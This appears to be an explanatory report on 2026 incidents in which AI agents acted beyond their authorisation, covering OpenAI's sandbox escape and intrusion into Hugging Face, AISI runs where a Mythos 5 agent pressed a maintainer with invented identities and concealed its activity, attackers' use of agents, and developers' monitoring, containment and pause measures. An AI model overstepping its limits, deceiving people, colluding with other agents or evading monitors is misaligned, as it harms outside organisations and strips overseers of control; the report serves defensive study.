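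OpenAI sends notices even when it cannot tell whether the owner meant the information to be public, so a notice does not establish that an agent hacked the recipient or saw private data. In more serious cases, the review found agents using exposed credentials, injecting commands into websites and bypassing access restrictions. The review is unfinished and OpenAI expects to send more notices, so an organisation that has not received one may still have been affected. Hugging Face was still the most severe case OpenAI had identified, according to an October 1 Reuters report carried by CNA.

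OpenAI also began publishing incident reports in batches. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first six reports under a new disclosure framework in September. Four more followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the incidents "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

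The disclosures vary widely in severity. While trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task, one model posted a researcher's GitHub token, a credential for the code-hosting service, in a public repository, which could have let a stranger into the researcher's account. In a case OpenAI disclosed on November 18, an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them and no data was lost. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI suspects but is not certain that training meant to help models resist prompt injection contributed to the email case.

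### AISI's 122 runs on the live internet

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents had acted without permission on the live internet during its tests. It was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, and seven models made 122 attempts in total. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off developers' cyber filters to measure what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions, in ten of the attempts.

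| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

A Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. It had decided to solve its exercise through a supply-chain attack and proposed malicious code for a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment.

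The same agent sent people files and messages meant to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. Agents working on separate attempts also helped one another, as OpenAI's had on their message board. One left a public offer of collaboration on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public. The model also made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet, with attack code on it. The setup did not work, and there is no evidence that an outside system contacted the server.

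AISI found no resulting harm, but the agents had been active for up to three days before anyone stopped them. On July 28 a general security monitor detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the source of internet traffic. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. They had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran. AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert.

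AISI had given the agents the connection they used, so they did not have to escape. According to OpenAI, the task prompt identified the simulated networks they could attack and listed several systems as out of bounds. It included no rules for using the wider internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. Those runs resemble the unsolvable tasks in OpenAI's tests, but the mistake cannot fully explain the agents' behavior, because they also broke the limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

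AISI describes the evidence as mixed on how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Scientific American reports that AISI still called the case its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour on a real person without specific instructions to do so.

### Why test rates do not carry over to ordinary use

Agents took unsanctioned action in about 8% of AISI's runs, and in about 21% of the runs with Mythos 5. These figures don't measure how likely a customer's agent is to attack a stranger's system, because AISI chose hacking tasks, removed filters that would normally block dangerous requests, and gave the agents tools and a difficult goal. An agent sorting invoices for a customer may have similar tools, but the other conditions would not apply.

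Earlier runs also influenced later ones, because the accounts and instructions that one agent left on GitHub made it easier for later agents to misbehave. The nine Mythos 5 runs are therefore weaker evidence than nine independent runs would be. They show that the model could misbehave in this way and did so more than once, but they are little help in estimating how often it would do so in a different test.

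Anthropic's review found six breaches in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned action in about one run in twelve, which shows how much the test conditions matter. Both organisations were testing hacking ability without the usual filters, but Anthropic counted successful breaches while AISI included failed attempts. Most of Anthropic's test environments also had no internet connection. It would be misleading to quote either number as the rate at which Claude attacks outsiders.

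A low rate in ordinary use would still matter because companies run agents so often. If agents went wrong once in a million tasks, a service handling ten million tasks a day would produce about ten cases in that time. To measure the real rate, someone would have to sample customers' runs with normal safeguards in place and check what the agents did on other people's systems.

AISI tests hacking skill separately from conduct, using a simulated 32-step network intrusion. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later succeeded in two of ten. AISI estimated that the same work would take a human expert about 20 hours. But no defenders were watching the simulated network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. Mythos Preview struggled when AISI tested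 it against a hardened network with active defences. Both developers have since built newer models, so these results are better read as a minimum for what models can do in late 2026.

### From Claude in 2025 to automatic exploits in 2026

Attackers have also begun using AI agents to break into systems, though the evidence is patchier. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it assessed with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers presented the work to Claude as legitimate security work, and Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote exploits, entered systems and removed data. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that the AI carried out an estimated 80–90% of the operation, compressing months of skilled work into a few days.

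The percentage comes from Anthropic, which could see how the attackers used its model. It measures the share of work, and a person who does a tenth of the work may still make the decisions that the rest depends on. GTG-1002 is a good starting point for the history of attackers' agents because it shows a capable group handing over most of the work, but it does not show that someone without skills could have done the same.

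In September 2026, Google described attacks with less human involvement. In one case, investigated by its security company Mandiant, an intruder compromised an organisation's cloud systems and set up several cooperating agents there. The intruder used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours. The agents managed the scanning and fixed problems as they arose, and the attacker obtained thousands of credentials belonging to other parties. The traffic carried legitimate network addresses because it came from the victim's cloud systems. Google still said it had not seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*.

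In October, Symantec published an analysis of an agent designed to carry out whole attacks. Its researchers had captured the agent's instructions during the summer with a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval and included about 74 tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agent was supposed to scan for targets, steal credentials, install programs that generate cryptocurrency, and reinfect systems after their owners had cleaned them. The honeypot did not run the attacker's tools, so Symantec has good evidence of what the operators wanted the agent to do, but the 100,000-action limit does not show what it achieved.

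The FBI issued an alert on November 13 about ARTEX, an open-source system of agents made for penetration testing, the practice of paying specialists to attack a company's systems and report the weaknesses. Attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, health care, energy and other sectors. Attackers are also using similar tools, including CAIRN and PentAGI, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. These tools can exploit simple flaws and adapt to the target's responses. Google found that for now they trade concealment for speed, leaving traces that help defenders detect them.

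Google also changed its assessment in November. It reported that attackers had, for the first time, fully automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws. The evidence was an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent, which was connected to several AI models. When the makers of a popular web application announce a fix, the system compares the old and new code to find the flaw, then writes an exploit and runs it. The server also held stolen data, and its traffic suggested that its operators were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

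The system automated turning a published flaw into a working attack, the step that Koch expected agents to speed up. This is a real change from September, but the system did not run a criminal campaign by itself. People still built it, connected it to AI models and presumably chose what kind of website to attack. A comment in its settings described it as a pilot.

Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. These figures are consistent with a faster pace of exploitation, but they don't prove that agents caused it. Better detection or a busy month could account for part of the rise. AI also produces many exploits that don't work. After developers of the PHP programming language fixed two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online. They failed, but defenders still had to check them.

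### Stolen access to AI models

An attacker's agent needs a model to run on, and Google named the cost of premium models and computing power as one of the main barriers to using AI in attacks. Some attackers avoid this cost by stealing access, which is called LLMjacking. They look for AI services that an organisation has left open to the internet, or for keys that let them use a commercial model at the owner's expense. The agent that Symantec captured was built to run on stolen access, so the owner of that access would pay for attacks on other people.

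In some cases Mandiant handled in 2026, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day, and in the worst case they reached $1 million before the victim stopped them. One botnet, a group of hijacked computers under common control, made millions of requests to AI models in about 24 hours before anyone revoked the leaked credentials. Help Net Security reports that underground shops resell stolen access for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, the small units of text that models process.

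Stolen access also makes an agent harder to trace. A developer that notices abuse sees the victim's account first, and closing it may cut off a legitimate customer while the attacker switches to another key. Google found a server with a dashboard for managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services. An agent with access to that many secrets could lose any one key with little interruption to its work.

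### What recurs, and what nobody can count

Exposed credentials appear in cases involving both developers and attackers. OpenAI's agents reached the FBI's statistics with keys that other people had left in public, and GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a token from another developer's agent. During the Hugging Face attack, agents used exposed account credentials at at least four other services, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*. An agent can test a key in moments, so a forgotten key may be more useful to it than a flaw that is difficult to exploit.

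Agents can also get into systems through trusted software sources. Mythos 5 reached 15 machines through PyPI without choosing any of them, and the agent in AISI's test tried to use an open-source project in the same way. Ordinary malware shows how far such an attack can spread. SC Media reports that in May a self-spreading program compromised more than 170 packages with over 518 million combined downloads and exploited the settings files of AI coding assistants. A suspected North Korean group changed similar files in victims' code repositories so that starting Claude Code would download a backdoor. In these last two cases, people used developers' own AI tools to get into the developers' machines.

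Agents also sent information and requests through services that had nothing to do with their task. OpenAI's agents left answers on wikis and text-sharing sites and used a university's link shortener. Criminals worked from a victim's cloud. The owners of these services may see only odd edits or a burst of traffic, and the target sees requests from an address it has little reason to distrust.

The cases can't be added into a meaningful total, because one incident can affect many organisations and the same organisation can appear in several lists. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 is the number of organisations notified. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed on November 16 alleges at least 80 cyber incidents, but no court has tested the allegations. Inc. Russia reports that the complaint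 mentions RubyGems, a package registry, as well as the German wiki and Australian government sites that appear in other reports.

OpenAI's list may be long partly because the company has searched hard. Its spokesperson told reporters that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge. The tests at Irregular make that plausible, but the claim is also useful to a company facing a lawsuit. A developer's claims about a rival's model are also open to doubt. The AI company Cohere said in October that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test.

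Most cases are known only because the organisation responsible checked its own records. The wiki posts survived because they were on public pages, and Google learned how exploit_agent worked from a server its operator had left exposed. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on private hardware and secures the server, no developer has logs to review, and victims may never learn that an agent was involved.

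## How far can developers control the agents they build?

Developers can make unauthorised actions by their agents much rarer, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to have ruled them out. In 2026 both companies changed how they train models, added checks on what agents do, paused some training and testing, and cut agents off from the live internet during much of their research. Most of the evidence that these measures work comes from the companies themselves. Most of the measures also work only while the developer runs the model.

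### Training agents to stop

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards an agent for good results, so the most direct way to change the agent's conduct at this stage is to change what earns the reward. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes wider use of graders (systems that score an agent's work) that assess how the agent completed a task as well as whether it did. Unlike the test in July, these graders reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. New exercises also teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions and to keep to their original permissions after they find exposed credentials.

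The agents' earlier training had some effect. Several agents read the July message board and refused to join in, and one called the attack "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. Another paused before running code on Hugging Face because its instructions did not cover real outside systems. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the agent that had paused took this as authorisation and went ahead. It had understood the limit correctly but ignored it after a message from an agent with no authority to change it. OpenAI's new exercises address that weakness, but the company described them without giving results.

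Anthropic found similar problems outside hacking tests. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* covers a company review from October. When Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's scientific analysis tool, it found and exploited a flaw in the tool to run commands on the university's server. In another run, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information, which was caught as spam. Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact. Good conduct learned in coding had apparently not carried over reliably to the web, so the company is extending its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use. It is also removing or repairing training tasks that reward models for getting round tool restrictions.

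It is hard to write rewards that separate cheating from ingenuity because, as OpenAI points out, users often want an agent to find hidden shortcuts. Training runs are also so large that some tasks will be broken by accident, and each of these can reward the wrong behavior. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. Anthropic has also said that alignment training alone may not be enough.

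### Instructions and the software around the model

In a finished product, the developer places standing instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of the user's request. The software around the model determines which tools it has and when it must ask permission. The system prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

After the July intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks systems outside its task. Giving the model a product's instructions and software could cut the rate of these attacks by more than 99%, compared with the short, generic instructions that OpenAI uses when it tests research models.

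The finding is preliminary. OpenAI says the tendency "can" drop that far, which may describe the best result rather than the average. It attributes the drop to ChatGPT's instructions and software in one part of its report and to Codex's in another. It gives neither the underlying rates nor the number of runs. The instructions and software changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Still, even a reduction several times smaller would be valuable, and a developer can get it without retraining the model.

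About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven. That figure is only an illustration, because the agents influenced one another. With so few willing to attack, the message board might never have drawn in the rest. But one agent may be enough if it shares what it finds, as the agent that posted 14 users' keys did in July. A hundredfold cut in attacking agents therefore would not necessarily reduce the chance of an intrusion by as much.

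Agents also sometimes ignore clear instructions. In one of the runs Anthropic reviewed, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a live website even though its instructions were to stop before that step. Many companies also build their own agents on a developer's model, with their own instructions and software, and OpenAI's result provides little evidence of how those agents behave.

### A second model that reviews risky actions

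Codex also has an auto-review mode, in which a second model reviews any action that needs elevated permission before the software carries it out. It can block the action or refer it to the user. OpenAI ran auto-review on records of agents involved in the July attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tested.

Replaying old records cannot show how an agent would have responded to being blocked, and a determined agent would have tried something else. Suppose a reviewer misses one dangerous action in ten. If an agent tries ten different dangerous actions and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 65%. If the first flag ends the run, the chance falls to 10%, because a dangerous action gets through only if the reviewer misses the first one. The protection a reviewer gives therefore depends heavily on what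 happens after it flags an action.

Auto-review also has gaps in coverage. It examines only actions that need elevated permission, so someone has to identify those actions correctly. OpenAI recommends the mode to customers, but some may not use it.

### Why the gap lay in research

None of these product safeguards protected Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI ran its capability tests without them. Models in development may also have incomplete safety training. OpenAI relied on the sandbox to make up for both gaps, which left some of its most capable agents with the fewest other safeguards.

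OpenAI had monitoring software that examines agents' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble and alerts staff. It covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but not the July evaluations. OpenAI later calculated that its improved system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But the company had already used its investigation to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch new kinds.

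OpenAI's written policy also focused on release. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. The same passage requires safeguards during development only at the next level, "Critical", whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. On August 7, Astra, the company's next flagship, became the first model that OpenAI judged might be Critical in cybersecurity. By then, agents running on models that OpenAI had not rated Critical had broken into another company.

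OpenAI extended monitoring to all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). For Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Companies under pressure to save money could be tempted to cut back on monitoring, especially after a long period without incidents.

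### Containment after July

OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes and strengthened their isolation. Risky code must now run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates it from the real one. The sandbox and the wider group of machines have independent network controls, so the failure of one should not open a path to the internet. OpenAI also built what it calls an offline world, a stored collection of web pages and applications where agents can practise browsing without accessing live sites.

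On September 20, an agent in training escaped its offline environment through a configuration mistake and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and assigned teams of its strongest models to attack the research environment (red-teaming). According to the company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), these agents found previously unknown flaws, ways to escape from virtual machines, and hardware channels through which separate agents could communicate. They found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit" while hiding from the monitors. OpenAI made the fixes it considered necessary and resumed the training on October 1.

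OpenAI does not claim that no route existed. The research network still had a few outside connections for measurement, logging and sign-in. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that its agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one" of these services, which gave them limited internet access. OpenAI has since patched software and tightened its network restrictions. The red-teaming gives more reason to trust the new environment than the one that failed in July, which OpenAI had also tested. But the attacking models may miss flaws that a more capable model would find, and training is meant to produce a more capable model. OpenAI has reserved computing power to keep repeating the red-teaming.

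In October, Anthropic restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It moved some public tests offline and dropped others. Its new detection and blocking tools stopped all the cases it had just reported. This is a sensible minimum, but Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like, so the result doesn't show that the tools would stop unfamiliar ones.

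Isolation suits research much better than everyday use, because an agent needs the web to book travel or compare prices for a customer. OpenAI says it will restore broader access during training when its safeguards have improved enough to justify it, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company has not explained what those improvements would look like. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a future decision to reconnect meets the standard or lowers it.

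### Stopping a run in time

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs before July but did not stop the tests. The company has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most serious alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The monitoring system aims to send its alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, so under these targets a decision could take an hour. In July, agents posted credentials from Hugging Face's live systems on their message board less than half an hour after obtaining them, but took nearly 13 hours to spread from one worker to several clusters. Stopping the run after an hour would have been too late to keep the credentials from other agents, but it could have prevented most of the spread.

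In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping research work. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that the software running a model must ask Control Room for permission before producing a response. Control Room refuses if somebody has stopped the task. The monitoring system can also order a stop without waiting for a person. Output ends within 35 seconds of the decision, and OpenAI is working to remove this delay.

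If Control Room fails or an attacker interferes with it, the system blocks all requests to the models until Control Room recovers. At launch, this rule applied to frontier research, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. The rule is important because July's agents had gained control of services that OpenAI relied on. But the 35 seconds begin only once a person or the monitor recognises the problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that outside testers METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses during a pilot review, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

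### Restricting cyber capabilities

A developer can also limit who can use a model for hacking. OpenAI's public products have filters that detect and block dangerous cyber requests. In OpenAI's own evaluations, these filters would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym responses as unsafe. Axios reported that when the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, it limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. A separate model for security work, GPT-6 Cyber, followed on November 5.

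These limits mainly hinder people who want to attack someone. They do less about an agent that goes beyond an ordinary task, because the user never made a dangerous request for the filter to refuse. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) also argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that a series of harmless-looking steps can lead to a harmful result. They argue that removing hacking material from the training data does not solve this, because finding and exploiting a flaw draws on the same general skill as writing and repairing software.

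This position paper does not measure how often filters fail. The GTG-1002 campaign of 2025 supports part of its argument, since the attackers got Claude's help by presenting an intrusion as legitimate security testing. Filters still make an attack harder and give the developer a chance to notice it. They also inconvenience defenders, who need many of the same abilities to test their own systems.

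### Pauses and withheld models

When other measures look inadequate, a developer can stop training or decline to release a model. OpenAI did both in 2026. Anthropic announced on August 31, in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

| Decision | What prompted it | Latest reported position |
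|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber ability | Ended after two weeks, in August |
| OpenAI holds back its largest planned training run | The same two developments | Restarted on August 28 |
| OpenAI pauses frontier training | Agent reached an outside chatbot on September 20 | Resumed on October 1 without live internet |
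| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | Still held back on November 18 |
| Anthropic halts external cyber evaluations | Breaches during its own tests | Further limits on live internet access since October |

OpenAI used the August pause to strengthen its research environments and test them with attacks, and it moved staff to security and alignment. It says the cost and the delay to its research were great, but it doesn't put a figure on the cost.

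The strongest example of restraint is OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters, the company shelved the release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Holding back a finished model means losing sales, and customers can move to a competitor. The decision also addressed the behaviour that had caused the summer's incidents, whereas after a short pause in training the same model could still have been released.

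### Safety cases before large training runs

On September 28 OpenAI proposed a more regular way of making such decisions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a complete, evidence-backed argument about the risks of an activity, as already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

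For a training run, a company might argue that an agent cannot reach the internet, and support this by describing the barriers and the results of attacks on them. The argument would also have to cover how staff respond to alerts and what they learned from earlier incidents. Writing this down forces the company to state its assumptions. A reviewer who saw OpenAI's assumption about Artifactory in writing could have asked what would happen if agents found another use for it.

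OpenAI quickly put its proposal into practice, and by October 23 it had made intensive red-teaming part of the safety cases it uses to decide whether frontier training can proceed. Control Room now requires an approved safety justification for every research task in which a model acts as an agent. But OpenAI both writes and approves these arguments. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject, with oversight from a board committee. In nuclear power, by contrast, a regulator can keep a plant closed if it does not accept the safety argument.

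### Restraint under commercial pressure

In 2026, OpenAI interrupted training twice and withheld a model, although no law had ordered it to. This contradicts the criticism that voluntary restraint fails because companies will never slow down when it costs them money. The decisions show that a developer can stop, at least for a few weeks and after a public embarrassment, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do if stopping meant falling a year behind.

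The interruptions to training were short, and the company that paused decided when to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest training run ten days after announcing that the run was on hold. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after judging that the model might have critical cyber abilities. The new safeguards may have justified both decisions, but outsiders largely had to trust OpenAI on that. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers consider OpenAI's access for embedded outside evaluators far narrower than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

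ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a lawsuit by California's attorney general, which alleges that OpenAI has a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability." The decision to let the June test continue supports the allegation, though OpenAI's pauses are evidence against it.

Competition has also changed developers' written commitments. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped that promise and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* similarly lets the company change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

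Such conditions are reasonable in that if only the more careful developer stops, a less careful one may take the lead, and the public may end up no safer. But in a close race no company has a significant lead, so a promise like Anthropic's lapses when competition is strongest. Each company can then cite the others as its reason to continue. Anthropic still halted some of its work in August, months after weakening the promise. A company may therefore do more than its policy requires, but its customers and the operators of shared infrastructure cannot count on it to do so.

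Voluntary restraint has worked as a response to particular failures, but there is much less evidence that developers would maintain it for long if a competitor refused to stop.

### Published weights and stolen access

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, or weights, anyone running the model can leave out the developer's filters, monitoring and standing instructions. They can also train it further, which Zhuo and colleagues note can weaken its safety training at low cost. The developer cannot recall the copies or force their owners to install a better safeguard.

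A developer's private weights can leak or be stolen. After July, OpenAI moved the research model's weights into restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. Stolen access to a hosted model is less serious in one respect, because the model still runs on the developer's machines and its filters still apply. But those filters may allow much more if the thief takes over the account of a customer approved for security work.

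OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open ones, will soon have abilities comparable to those of its July agents. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail the leading closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Counting from the Hugging Face attack, comparable open-weight models would appear between November 2026 and February 2027. These dates are rough because tests of separate cyber skills do not measure whether hundreds of agents can carry out a long intrusion together. An attacker would also need hardware, and the agents in the July attack used very large amounts of computing power.

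The lag gives defenders a limited period in which most of the best tools for finding flaws belong to companies that can control who uses them. Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to use that kind of advantage by building agents that can attack, confining them to audited test networks, and using what they find to predict real attacks. OpenAI's red-teaming in September gave outsiders one such benefit when its agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool built into widely used web software, and OpenAI reported it.

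Brotli's developers corrected the mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew that it was a security problem. They did not release a new version, so people who relied on official releases kept running the faulty one until after OpenAI's agents found the flaw in September. That delay was about as long as the upper end of the Institute's estimate. A few months' warning is useful only if repairs reach the machines that need them before published models catch up.

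## Which technical measures limit what a determined agent can reach?

Until flaws are fixed, an operator has to limit how far an agent can get by exploiting them. One barrier alone does not reliably limit an agent that keeps trying, but several together can if they fail for unrelated reasons, the agent cannot save its progress, and no single credential opens them all. Package registries and code hosts have moved a long way toward this kind of layered defense since 2025, largely in response to self-spreading programs known as the Shai-Hulud worms.

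### The arithmetic of persistence

Suppose a route into a system works once in 1,000 tries, and each try is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 tries and 95% for 3,000. An agent can keep trying long after a person might give up, and many agents can try at once. If 1,200 agents, about as many as used July's message board, each tried once, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 70%.

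Extra barriers help most when an agent has to pass them all in the same try. If three independent barriers each fail once in 100 tries, all three will fail together once in a million. But an agent that keeps its progress can get through them one at a time, which takes an average of 100 tries each, or 300 in total. If one credential opens all three, the agent only has to find that credential.

An operator can also periodically rebuild machines and replace credentials so that the agent has to start again from outside. The table shows how much this helps when each barrier fails once in 100 tries.

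| What the agent faces | Average tries needed |
|---|---|
| Three barriers that it must pass in a single try | 1,000,000 |
| Three barriers in turn, with progress wiped every 10 tries | about 88,000 |
| Three barriers in turn, with progress wiped every 100 tries | about 1,200 |
| Three barriers in turn, with progress kept | 300 |
| One credential that opens all three, found once in 100 tries | 100 |

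The failure rates of real barriers aren't known, and an agent learns from each refusal, so its tries are not independent. Once it finds a flaw, the barrier may fail every time. The table is therefore better for comparing designs than for predicting break-ins. It supports three rules: barriers should fail for different reasons, an agent's progress should expire quickly, and no single key should open everything. Expiry times also have to account for the agent's speed. A credential that lasts an hour might allow a person ten tries and an agent thousands, so it should also have a limit on the number of requests.

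### The three rules in July 2026

OpenAI's barriers were less independent than they looked. Its outbound controls exempted the package store, so an agent got past both by exploiting one flaw in the store. On July 19, agents used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take over its host machine. A container shares its host's kernel, so a single kernel flaw can compromise both. A virtual machine runs its own kernel, which is one reason OpenAI now requires virtual machines for risky code.

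Agents also kept some of what they had gained after OpenAI's repairs. On July 20, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. But agents had also copied the signing key that the store uses to mark administrator passes as genuine. Anyone with that key can make new passes, so cancelling the old ones achieves little. Some of the agents' files were in an account at an outside company, so rebuilding OpenAI's machines could not erase them. Replacing credentials, which makes saved copies useless, is safer than relying on finding every copy.

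Both companies also broke the rule against shared keys, OpenAI in its package store and Hugging Face on its dataset workers. Separate keys would have contained part of the damage, but they would not have fixed the flaws in the store. Even with all three rules in place, an agent can exploit a newly discovered flaw until someone fixes it.

### Platforms that open strangers' files

Chizhik (2026), in *Hugging Face Hacked*, notes that the two features agents exploited in Hugging Face's dataset previews were there for convenience. He argues that any system that processes outside data needs the same controls as a CI runner, a machine that automatically builds and tests code. Operators of CI runners already expect to run other people's code, but a service that reads datasets can look harmless until a file makes it do something other than read data.

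A safer service would open each file in its own disposable virtual machine with no network access, take out the finished preview and destroy the machine. The worker would have no credentials that stay valid from one job to the next. If the worker had to fetch the file from storage, the platform could issue a key that reads only that file and expires within minutes. An agent that took over the worker could then reach little more than the file it had uploaded.

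The July incident provides some evidence that narrow credentials limit an agent's reach, since they stopped one agent from searching a wider cluster. After the intrusion, Hugging Face closed the two routes, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing more secrets than the known theft required. It also tightened its admission controls, which decide what programs a cluster will accept. In its July disclosure, Hugging Face did not say whether dataset workers still hold standing credentials.

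This isolation uses more computing time and slows previews, and users may lose features that depend on running code from a dataset. A small platform could drop previews and let people download the files. That costs almost nothing, but it moves the danger to users' own computers, which are often less well protected.

### Package registries after the Shai-Hulud worms

In September 2025 a worm began spreading through npm, GitHub's registry for JavaScript packages. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) explains that the malicious code ran while a user installed an infected package. It searched the user's computer for tokens that the worm could use to keep spreading. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports that the attackers compromised 195 packages and published more than 500 malicious versions. GitHub stopped the worm by blocking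 uploads that contained known traces of it, according to Help Net Security's *After Shai-Hulud, GitHub tightens npm publishing security*.

Blocking known traces did not stop later versions. A second campaign followed in November, and among the secrets it had exposed, a researcher found long-lived PyPI credentials that still worked. PyPI (2025) revoked them and found no evidence of misuse. The security company Endor Labs reported in *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* that attackers used stolen tokens on June 8, 2026, to publish six infected bioinformatics packages on PyPI in under a minute. According to SC Media, another wave around that time, called Miasma, put backdoors into 32 Red Hat packages and led GitHub to disable 73 Microsoft repositories.

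The worms were malicious software rather than autonomous agents, but they exploited weaknesses that an agent could also use. Packages could run code as soon as someone installed them, and a stolen publishing token stayed valid for a long time.

Package registries have introduced trusted publishing to reduce the risk of stolen publishing tokens. A maintainer tells the registry which automated build process may publish a package, and for each release that process receives a token that expires quickly. No one has to keep a long-lived publishing key on their computer, where it could be stolen. The registry can also attach an attestation, a signed record of where the release came from, so users can notice when a new version did not come from the usual process.

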